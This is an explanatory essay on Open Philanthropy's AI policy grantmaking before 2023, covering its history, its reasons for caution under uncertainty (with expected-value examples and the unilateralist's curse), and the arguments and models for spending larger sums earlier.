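# Large early grants for AI policy before 2023: what they achieved and whether there should have been more

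## Who paid for AI policy work before 2023, and what they did not know

Before 2023, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, gave more money than any other private funder to policy work on the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It supported think tanks, university researchers and people starting careers in government, mostly in the United States and Britain. The money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017), and he and Tuna have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

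Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a research group that looks for the most effective charities. Tuna and Moskovitz went to GiveWell for advice in 2011, and together they set up GiveWell Labs to work out what a donor with millions or billions of dollars should fund in any cause and any country. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019. By then it had directed nearly $1 billion in grants to causes ranging from scientific research to farm animal welfare, according to its *Our History*. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of the organisation's history the staff had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", but by 2025 other donors had become a core part of the work. Before 2023, Open Philanthropy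 was therefore in practice deciding how to spend one couple's fortune.

### How the funder came to AI

Open Philanthropy named risks from AI a priority in March 2015, when few others were paying for work on the subject. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its survey of the field that year, listed one large donation, $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit. The two best-known research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

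Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in August 2015. The Future of Life Institute had invited research proposals and planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money on them. Nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, judged that good proposals would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000, which helped the institute support 37 projects. Most were technical, but they included a study of human control over autonomous weapons and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant both to fund the research and because the field's first formal call for proposals might draw in mainstream academics.

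A year later Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, announced a larger commitment in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay with the same title as the survey. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years, and he promised to give AI more senior staff time than any other cause in 2016. He did not promise more money, because he saw few projects ready to receive it. He knew of no other private funder of Musk's size, and Musk had by then turned to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky wanted institutions with real policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, but hardly any existed.

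### What the funder was trying to do, and what it could not tell

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the policy side of this work, described it in 2020 in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. His terms recur throughout the debate over these grants.

*AI governance* is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It includes, for example, a law that requires companies to test a system before release, or a company's private rule about which employees may copy its models. Muehlhauser stressed that the term covers more than governments, and he included both research on what good governance would look like and work to get it adopted.

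*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016) had introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which also used the agricultural revolution as a comparison. Because the definition depends only on effects, narrow systems can qualify. Muehlhauser gave the example of a few narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and help start an accidental war, though he thought this unlikely.

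An *intermediate goal* is a nearer-term aim that people pursue in the hope of improving the long-run outcome of AI, such as tighter regulation or better methods for showing that an AI system is safe. Funders cannot fund a good long-run outcome directly, so nearly every policy grant has an intermediate goal, stated or not.

Muehlhauser's difficulty was with these goals. He gave two examples that people in the field commonly debated. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk by making developers more careful, or it might increase the risk by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might help, because quicker economic growth could make politics less of a fight over fixed shares and so make cooperation easier. But it would also leave less time to build and test the technical and political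 means of managing the technology.

*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm overall. A funder who backs a campaign for a licensing law, for example, may doubt whether the law would do good, as well as whether it will pass. Muehlhauser reported meeting this problem more often in AI governance than in the technical safety research that Open Philanthropy also funded, where a failed project usually wastes money but does no further damage.

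The remedy would be *strategic clarity*, which means understanding enough about how AI will develop to know which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Someone who knew that the most dangerous systems would come from two or three American companies, for example, could judge much better whether American regulation could drive the danger abroad. Open Philanthropy did not have that understanding in 2020. Muehlhauser wrote that it had no concrete list of goals because its expectations about where each goal would lead were still changing as it learned more.

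### Why uncertainty did not stop the giving

Open Philanthropy was willing to take risks. In April 2016 it had committed itself to *hits-based giving*, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. It illustrated the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected number of deaths prevented is 500 in both cases, so a funder who cares only about the expected good should be indifferent between them. The historical model was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which helped to start the Green Revolution.

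On this reasoning, a funder can accept a 90% chance that a grant achieves nothing. A real chance of making things worse is harder to accept, because harm subtracts from the value of the successes. In Muehlhauser's illustration, a one-in-five chance of serious harm halves a grant's expected value. That loss matters because funders set a *funding bar*, the minimum expected benefit per dollar they require of a grant. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) asked where that bar should lie once staff had investigated a grant. Open Philanthropy's traditional answer was "100x", meaning that a $1 million grant should produce benefits worth about $100 million. In 2020 it was still deciding what threshold to apply to grants whose benefits lay far in the future. Whatever the threshold, uncertainty about whether achieving a policy goal would help or hurt could push that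 goal below the bar, even when success was more likely to help.

One way round the problem was the *capacity grant*, which pays for people, institutions or expertise without pushing a particular policy. It might fund a university centre that briefs officials on AI, but not a campaign to pass a named bill. Karnofsky made the case for such grants in 2016, arguing that philanthropists are well placed to give steady support while a field grows, and to choose groups for their leadership and mission without demanding immediate plans for impact. He said he would consider backing institutions that analysed regulation carefully and publicly, even if their advice for the foreseeable future was to do nothing.

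Many such grants support *field-building*, which means increasing the number and skill of the people and organisations working on a subject. Scholarships for students who want to work on AI policy are a simple example. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed field-building among four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy favoured. The others were research on how AI might develop, training and advice for governments and companies, and support for the few intermediate goals it had come to trust. In their 2025 retrospective, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, attributed its early focus on research, institutions and talent to the same uncertainty. They added that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded grantees who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies.

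A funder that makes a capacity grant passes on to the institute's staff its uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm. The staff will eventually recommend something, and they may be wrong. The funder is betting that they will know more by then than it knew when it made the grant. This holds only if the staff are good and their recommendations are some way off.

### The Nunn-Lugar example

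Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with an example from nuclear security. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of nuclear material, and more than a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities. Two private foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on preventing proliferation. Its work included a study of who would control the Soviet arsenal as the state fell apart, written by Ash Carter, then at Harvard and later US Secretary of Defense, and several colleagues.

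Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and Nunn later recalled that it took only three to four weeks to build a consensus among senators. The resulting programme, known as Cooperative Threat Reduction or Nunn-Lugar, gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and technical help to dismantle weapons and guard what remained. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

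This is close to an ideal result for a funder of policy research, because modest spending on a few experts was followed by a government programme that no foundation could have afforded. It is evidence that paying people to write reports can reduce a catastrophic risk. Muehlhauser used it only to make that point, and said explicitly that he was not comparing AI to loose warheads or calling for arms control.

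The case is less clear, however, when we consider the *counterfactual effect* of the foundations' money, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a bill would have passed a month later anyway, the grant only sped it up by a month. Muehlhauser's own notes give a reason for doubt. They include a passage from a book by Carter and William Perry, who recall that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them. Nunn gave the report much more credit, and described its effect on him as "astounding". Both accounts can be true, in which case the foundations probably improved and sped up a programme that others were already working on.

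The senators also had an easier question to answer. Some of their colleagues might object to the cost, but it was clear without any theory of the future that fewer unguarded warheads would make the world safer. Nobody in 2020 could name an AI policy that would so clearly do the same.

### The other funders

Open Philanthropy was never the only funder. Musk's $10 million came first. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation came to AI through its cybersecurity programme. Its *Georgetown University* grant record shows $2 million over two years, awarded in November 2019, for work on AI and cyber operations at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, backed scientific talent and technology policy, including AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed money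 that came mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early donor to AI safety groups. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, opened in February 2022 and closed that November when his exchange collapsed.

In the year that Hewlett committed about $1 million annually to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Open Philanthropy was committing $11 million annually. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's public record of the grant, describes it as large compared with the funder's other individual grants to date, but adds that yearly giving on AI risk was still lower than its giving to either global health or scientific research. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that spending on AI governance varied widely from year to year, depending on the staff time and opportunities available.

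The grants and programmes that bear most on whether this approach worked are these, by date:

- **2017:** a grant to OpenAI. Muehlhauser estimated that between 35% and 90% of it supported governance work.
- **2017, 2018 and 2020:** grants to Yale and then Oxford for research led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, the origin of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).
- **2018 and 2020:** smaller grants to established Washington organisations, among them the Wilson Center, for training and advice on AI policy.
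- **January 2019:** $55 million to Georgetown University to found CSET.
- **January and August 2021:** a further $8 million and $38.92 million to CSET.
- **2021:** the launch of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which prepared people for jobs in US technology policy.
- **Before 2023:** philanthropic support for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that advises government on extreme risks.

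## The case for caution

Open Philanthropy's staff were cautious about AI policy because they could not tell which policies were good, even though they thought good policy might prevent a catastrophe.

### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Muehlhauser set out the basic calculation in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its grants. If a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If it instead has a 40% chance of producing the benefit, a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000, even though it is still twice as likely to help as to harm.

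If the chance of success stays at 40% and the chance of harm is *p*, the expected value is 40 − 100*p* units.

| Chance of harm | Chance of no effect | Expected value (units) | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 30 | $33,333 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 0 | no expected benefit |

If the chance of harm, *p*, is 40%, the grant is worth nothing on average, and above 40% the funder would do better to keep the money. As *p* approaches 40%, the cost per unit rises slowly at first and then steeply, so mistakes about *p* matter most when the odds of help and harm are close. A funder who estimates *p* at 30% when it is really 40% expects to buy a unit for $100,000 but on average gets nothing.

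The funding bar makes the test stricter. If a funder requires at least 25 units from each $1 million, the example grant passes only if the chance of harm is 15% or less. If the bar is 4 units, the grant passes with a chance of harm up to 36%. Doubt about whether a grant will help or harm therefore rules out grants that would otherwise have barely passed, but it may not rule out outstanding ones. Higher stakes can raise a grant above a fixed bar, but not if the grant is as likely to harm as to help. If the possible benefit and the possible harm were both ten times larger, a 40% chance of harm would still cancel a 40% chance of success.

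By 2021 Muehlhauser put Open Philanthropy's general bar closer to 1,000x than the traditional 100x, though he had not yet settled the threshold for grants aimed at the far future. He also noted that money withheld from a weak grant could go to another cause or be saved for a better opportunity. The harm from waiting depends on how soon the important decisions will come. Muehlhauser guessed that if a decisive period for AI came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. A funder who expects it to begin in 2045 loses little by waiting five years, but one who expects it in 2026 may miss the whole opportunity.

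This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Muehlhauser said. The probabilities in the example are invented. They illustrate how quickly doubt about whether a policy would help or harm reduces a grant's value, but they aren't estimates of how much doubt there was about any real policy.

### Why the doubt was hard to remove

In 2021, Muehlhauser, writing for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, reported that he and his colleagues had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as fast as they wanted. He attributed this to three bottlenecks.

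One was a shortage of people who shared the funder's longtermism, which gives great weight to how our actions affect the distant future. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of those had the skills for AI governance. The great majority of his grants had therefore gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and might never have heard of the idea.

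That would not matter much if the funder knew what to ask for, since someone can work for a good law without sharing the donor's reasons for wanting it. But Open Philanthropy lacked strategic clarity, which was the second bottleneck. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field, and he found very little agreement about which ones would do more good than harm. They also disagreed on more basic questions:

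- whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely
- whether anyone could reliably align a far more capable version of existing AI systems with human values
- how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe.

He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, although the growing number of veterans could partly explain this. He took the lack of consensus as a sign that the questions were hard, though he did not require consensus before acting.

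Muehlhauser's third bottleneck was that he found it difficult to define research projects on those questions that would help if people without a longtermist outlook carried them out. For example, if a funder asks a trade lawyer whether the United States should restrict exports of advanced chips, the lawyer may give an excellent answer about trade without considering whether the restrictions make a catastrophe less likely in 30 years. Few people could do the research without close direction, so the shortage of longtermists made it harder to gain the clarity that would have let the funder rely on other people.

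This is Muehlhauser's own account of private conversations, and it also explains why his team spent slowly. One reader, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, replied that he found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as making sure officials were equipped to decide well in a crisis. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of unpublished work of this kind, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. He said there was no consensus even on making governments generally better informed about AI, because some veterans thought it would not matter much and others thought it would do harm.

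Open Philanthropy later paid for a more systematic check, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, the think tank asked 229 people who knew the field how they would feel about funding each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. It shared the results only on request, so the public cannot use them to test Muehlhauser's account. Whether or not the bottlenecks limited how much his team could have spent well, the survey shows that the team was still trying to remove the second one at the end of 2022.

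### How a well-meant grant could do damage

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that government regulation of AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive, because it would slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or would drive research underground or abroad. He worried that if he paid people to think about the misuse of AI, they would have a reason to draw as much attention as possible to the subject, which would make hasty regulation more likely.

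He also worried that alarming publicity could make early enemies of AI researchers who disliked regulation, turning them against any discussion of the risks. The field would then lose the people best able to reduce those risks. His own enquiries only weakly supported this fear. He and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, spoke to 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But a few prominent researchers they suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk.

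*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes another danger. When each of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody, a harmful step will be taken if just one of them mistakenly thinks it is a good idea. For example, many people could have released rabbits into the Australian countryside in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly believing that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

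In the model, each person's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of judging the step to be good. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is 29% for two people, about 50% for four and 58% for five. The harmful step happens because the most optimistic person makes the decision, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

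This supports caution if Muehlhauser was right about how much the veterans disagreed. A funder who pays for a campaign that half the experts think dangerous may be the person who most overestimates its value. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or act only when their own estimate is well above zero. On one set of assumptions, the threshold for that estimate should be 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can. A high funding bar gives similar protection because it screens out projects that look only slightly good to their keenest supporter.

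The model also supports an argument against caution, because one person can sometimes block a good project as well as start a bad one. Bostrom and colleagues' example is a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council using its veto. Open Philanthropy could similarly block any project that only it could afford. If a project's true value is +1, a single funder will wrongly reject it about 16% of the time, while five independent funders will all reject it about once in 10,000 times. Having one dominant funder before 2023 therefore made rash grants less likely and missed opportunities more likely.

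Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, accepts that having more funders makes it more likely that a harmful project will find a backer, and that this danger is particularly serious in AI safety. But he argues that a handful of funders who compare notes can correct one another, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Lewars runs an advisory business for donors and manages a small fund, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest. His argument is sound as far as it goes, so the curse is a good reason to consult widely before making a disputed grant, but a weak reason for the largest funder to refuse one that most of its peers would support.

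### What caution paid for

Muehlhauser's 2020 footnotes list 37 grants made since 2015 that Open Philanthropy hoped would influence AI governance, nearly half of them from 2020. He guessed that 22 of the 37 supported governance work almost entirely. Open Philanthropy kept making grants, but its caution led it to direct the money towards four kinds of work.

Some grants paid for research, including work at GovAI, on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. A cautious funder would value this research because it could identify the harmful cases in advance, so that the funder could avoid them. In the example above, reliable knowledge of this kind would raise the grant's value from 20 units back to 40, so it is worth up to 20 units for each such grant.

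Open Philanthropy also backed the few goals it had come to trust. The main one was high assurance, meaning strong evidence that an AI system will behave as intended. Open Philanthropy paid for two reports on the subject, published in 2020. Better testing methods seem unlikely to raise the risk of catastrophe unless they give people false confidence or speed up the use of AI.

The other two kinds were field-building, and training and advice for governments and companies. Field-building included scholarships, careers advice, institutions, professional networks and ways for people to prove their expertise. Advice came from CSET and the Wilson Center, especially on competition between great powers. Both kinds put off the choice of policy until people knew more. In 2021, Muehlhauser similarly advised individuals to build skills and credibility in government or industry and use them once the right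 goals were clearer.

Seen this way, the $55 million grant that founded CSET was cautious, even though staff recorded reservations about it at the time. A new institute needs enough money to hire experts and keep them for several years. On this view, a small policy campaign could be a more reckless use of money than a very large research centre.

### Advice also takes sides

That reading is only partly convincing, because people who advise governments also shape policy, as Carter did with the Nunn-Lugar bill. Karnofsky had been willing to fund advice against regulation, and people who give that advice are taking a side too.

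CSET shows the same difficulty. In 2021 Muehlhauser listed its work on the semiconductor supply chain and related policy options among the research that had most informed his thinking about AI governance. The same research programme therefore gave the funder knowledge and gave officials proposals. In 2020 Muehlhauser also said he suspected that each piece of AI governance work he most admired, whoever had paid for it, had improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, and he usually still had some doubt about whether it had helped at all.

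Funding an institute is a bet that its staff will judge better than the funder would. In the numerical example, suppose the staff have the same 40% chance as the funder of recommending something useful, but only a 10% chance of recommending something harmful, instead of 20%. The grant is then worth 30 units instead of 20. If the staff judge no better than the funder, the grant is still worth 20 units, even if the funder meant to be neutral.

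Open Philanthropy's main answer is that it funded people who disagreed with each other. In November 2024 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, wrote that grantees often advocated different and sometimes nearly opposite policies, and that his own teams spent almost no time advocating specific ideas. This makes it less likely that one mistaken theory will guide everything the funder supports. But he also said that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre, whether or not his team funded them, and that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, which his team recommended to other donors instead. Funding field-building is therefore not neutral either, because a field can contain plenty of disagreement and still lean in one direction.

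### How Muehlhauser's view changed

Muehlhauser became more willing to name policies after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when politicians and the public began to pay much more attention to AI. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (April 2023), he wrote that much had changed and listed policies that he thought would probably reduce the risk, including licences for developing the most capable models, independent safety tests, tighter information security, reporting of AI incidents, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. The opinions were his own, and he disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares.

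He still thought that any of the 12 ideas could turn out to do net harm, and wrote that none had received enough scrutiny. He left American controls on chip exports off the list because he saw both advantages and disadvantages in them. A year earlier he had weakly favoured government subsidies for chip factories and AI research, but now he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind back. This is good evidence that uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm was a real reason for caution, since if he had paid for a campaign for subsidies in early 2022, he would have doubted its value within a year.

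The response to the list also bore out Karnofsky's worry about making enemies. *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a reprint on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, included a note that Muehlhauser was not speaking for Open Philanthropy. One critic still compared the proposal to require security features on advanced chips to "a complete surveillance society", and predicted that it would damage the reputation of effective altruism, the movement that much of Open Philanthropy's network came from.

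By 2024 Muehlhauser had gone from doubting whether regulation would help to supporting it. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and needed substantial regulation. Yet he said most of the funding still went to talent and basic knowledge, because he remained uncertain about how large the risks were, when they would arise and how to address them.

Others came to think that the shortage of concrete work had ended. By 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview summary from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports his view that the situation had "reversed completely" and that there were now many well-defined projects, both technical and non-technical. Policy may have changed less than technical research. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures research group's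 blog, Marsh still calls near-term AI policy confusing, apart from two recommendations, and warns that some attractive proposals fail once someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

The funder, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These totals do not measure spending on policy, but they include large grants of the kind Muehlhauser favoured in 2020. He and a colleague recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which was more than double what it had received over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving now says staff time is the main limit on its work.

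In July 2026 Muehlhauser handed most of the American policy work to Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney says philanthropy's job is to build capable institutions, so that there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate the trade-offs.

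## The case for larger and earlier grants

Watney's ideas can be ready when officials ask for them only if somebody has already paid to develop them. People who think Open Philanthropy should have spent more, and sooner, start from this delay between funding ideas and using them. They can accept most of Muehlhauser's doubts about particular policies and still think he should have built institutions and trained people faster.

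### Grants that do not depend on choosing a policy

A funder can support policy analysts without knowing whether a licensing law would do good, as long as it expects officials to make better decisions with good analysts to consult. Uncertainty about which policies are good therefore weakens the case for funding a campaign more than the case for funding analysts. It may even strengthen the case for analysts, since officials have little need for them when the right answer is obvious.

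Grants for research on which goals to pursue also build capacity, in a sense, and Open Philanthropy faced a direct complaint about this research at the time. Muehlhauser had warned in his 2021 post, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, that it was very hard. In July 2021 a reader called weeatquince, who also found useful goals easy to identify, replied that the work was "highly neglected" and probably "reasonably tractable". He had looked for the basic steps used in other long-term planning, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, and had found very little. He had also asked people at several research centres, including GovAI and CSET, where the gaps were. They repeatedly told him that nobody was working out which policies would lead to which goals, and that this was a job for some other organisation.

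Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was happening at any one time, though he thought past attempts had persuaded few people. But a list of possible goals, one of the steps weeatquince wanted, was the basis of the Rethink Priorities survey 15 months later. Open Philanthropy could have paid for such a survey in 2019, though it would have found fewer knowledgeable people to ask.

This problem partly applies to capacity grants too. Some veterans doubted even the goal of better-informed governments. weeatquince accepted part of the point, answering that officials needed good incentives and room to act as well as knowledge. An institute can supply knowledge much more easily than incentives or room to act.

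### Time that money cannot buy back

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving explained why it was funding AI safety groups so quickly: "Organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". A grant today is therefore worth more to a group than the same grant in two years. The funder expected a wave of new donors and wanted its grantees to be large enough by then to use the new money well. The same reasoning applies to political attention, which can also arrive in a wave.

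A new policy institute has to find a director, who recruits analysts, who then need time to learn the subject and publish something useful. Officials need time to find out whose work they can rely on. A bigger budget can speed up recruiting, but it does much less for the later steps, because each depends on the one before. Careers are even harder to speed up. A person who took a junior job in a congressional office in 2018 had five years' experience by 2023, and a grant made in 2023 could not have given a newcomer that much experience by the end of the year.

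Muehlhauser's own forecasts strengthen the case for earlier grants. He guessed in 2021 that the decisive period for AI would probably last between two and 15 years, and that national security and technology officials would make many of its most important decisions. If the period lasted two years and an institute took three to become useful, an institute funded when the period began would not be ready until a year after it ended.

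Something like this may have happened on a small scale after the release of ChatGPT. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger (2025), who runs the organisation, reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. He wrote that the Senate's 2023 AI forums led to no meaningful legislation the next year, California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and an organised lobby against safety regulation appeared. A group that received its first grant in early 2023 would have spent that year hiring and been ready to work only in 2024, when conditions were less favourable.

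Berger also wrote that Open Philanthropy had "in retrospect" been too slow to fund technical AI safety research, to which it committed roughly $50 million in 2024, and that it was "now playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. This is useful evidence for the calendar-time argument, because the funder had the money and still could not spend it quickly once it wanted to. It is weaker evidence that policy grants before 2023 were too small, because Berger was not writing about policy. In the same review he called the early spending on field-building "very prescient", which suggests that the early money was well spent but doesn't show whether additional money would have been.

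Campaigners for AI legislation have complained of a similar shortage. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated in his series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. One of his colleagues counted more than ten programmes that trained researchers and none that trained people to go straight into advocacy. If that count is right, the shortage will last for years after donors decide to end it. Green-Lowe had an interest in the question, because the series was partly an appeal for funds and his group later closed for lack of them. He also accepted that a new field needs some abstract research before it needs advocates, so his complaint is mainly about the years after 2022. For the earlier years, it supports training future advocates but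 gives little reason to have launched campaigns.

### Learning by making grants

Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that several people, including himself, had been trying for years to work out which goals were worth pursuing, and that it was not clear they understood much more than when they began. His advice to anyone who still wanted to try was to work first in a relevant part of government or at a leading AI company, to learn what the people there can and cannot do.

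This advice comes close to an argument for spending more. If people learn strategy partly by working on policy, a funder who pays more of them to do so will learn faster which officials want advice, which proposals survive questions from lawyers and engineers, and how capable its grantees are. A donor who made ten small grants to policy researchers in 2017 would have known by 2020 which two or three deserved large ones. Waiting until 2020 to make the small grants would have delayed that knowledge until 2023.

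However, funders learn less from policy grants than from, say, vaccine trials. If even the best work changes the odds of a good outcome only slightly, as Muehlhauser suspected, nobody can observe the change. A funder can easily see which institute gets meetings and press coverage, and may wrongly conclude that it is the one reducing the risk. Some mistakes also do harm before anyone learns from them. Berger wondered in 2025 whether "avoidable oversteps" by safety advocates had contributed to the backlash, and thought that the first draft of the Californian bill had roused at least some influential opponents. Advocates may have learned from that, but their opponents had organised by then. A research centre usually makes its mistakes less publicly, so the argument from learning supports small capacity grants more strongly than campaigns.

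### A model of when to spend

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on this was Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (October 2022), which examined how quickly donors should spend the money they had set aside for the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of it each year, and in some cases up to 35%, and estimated that donors were then spending at most 3%. Open Philanthropy had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, which they put at no more than 2.6% of the money it had for the purpose.

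The model has a single funder who controls all the money, starting with $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influencing how people develop AGI, and saves the rest. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, and the rate falls towards 8.5%. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, and chooses the spending plan that gives the best chance of success averaged over the possible dates.

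Policy grants fall under influence. If *I* is the stock of influence and *x* is what the funder spends on it each year, in millions of dollars, the stock changes at the rate

*x*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c* − 0.25*I*

The exponent 0.2 means that doubling a year's spending produces only about 1.15 times as much new influence. The term *I*^0.3 means that people who already have influence find it easier to get more. The factor *c* stands for competition. Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and let it fall to 0.02 as more groups try to influence AI companies and governments. Because of the last term, half of the influence disappears in about 2.8 years if the funder stops paying.

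The exponent expresses the calendar-time argument mathematically. Leaving the other terms aside, $10 million a year for four years buys about three times as much influence as $40 million in a single year. Competition also favours starting early, because it makes influence more expensive over time. Fading favours spending later, since only 37% of the influence bought at the start of 2019 would have remained at the start of 2023 without further spending. The equation therefore supports starting early and continuing much more than it supports a single large grant.

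Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median dates of AGI and three levels of difficulty, which correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher the chance of success would be than if the funder always spent 4% a year.

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
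|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

The increases are relative, so a 15% gain would turn a 20% chance of success into 23%. In each case, roughly half of the spending should go on influence. At the lowest rate, 5% of $4 billion, spending on influence would be about $100 million a year. By Cook and Corlouer's rough count, Open Philanthropy spent $111 million on influence in total since 2015.

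Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random within ranges he thought plausible, and looked for the plan that did best on average. The results were more modest. The best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) compared a funder who expected AGI around 2027 with one who expected it around 2039. Cook argued that donors were spending too little on either view, so they had reason to spend more without first settling when AGI would arrive.

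These numbers deserve less weight than their precision suggests. Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 inputs himself, after thinking about each for "at least five minutes", and sometimes no longer. He and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it left out research other people would do anyway. They also held the returns to spending constant, although they recognised that actual funders seemed to lack both staff to assess proposals and projects that could grow, which was Muehlhauser's complaint. Their model also allows spending to be wasteful but never harmful, so it leaves out the main reason for caution, which is that a grant could win influence for a bad policy.

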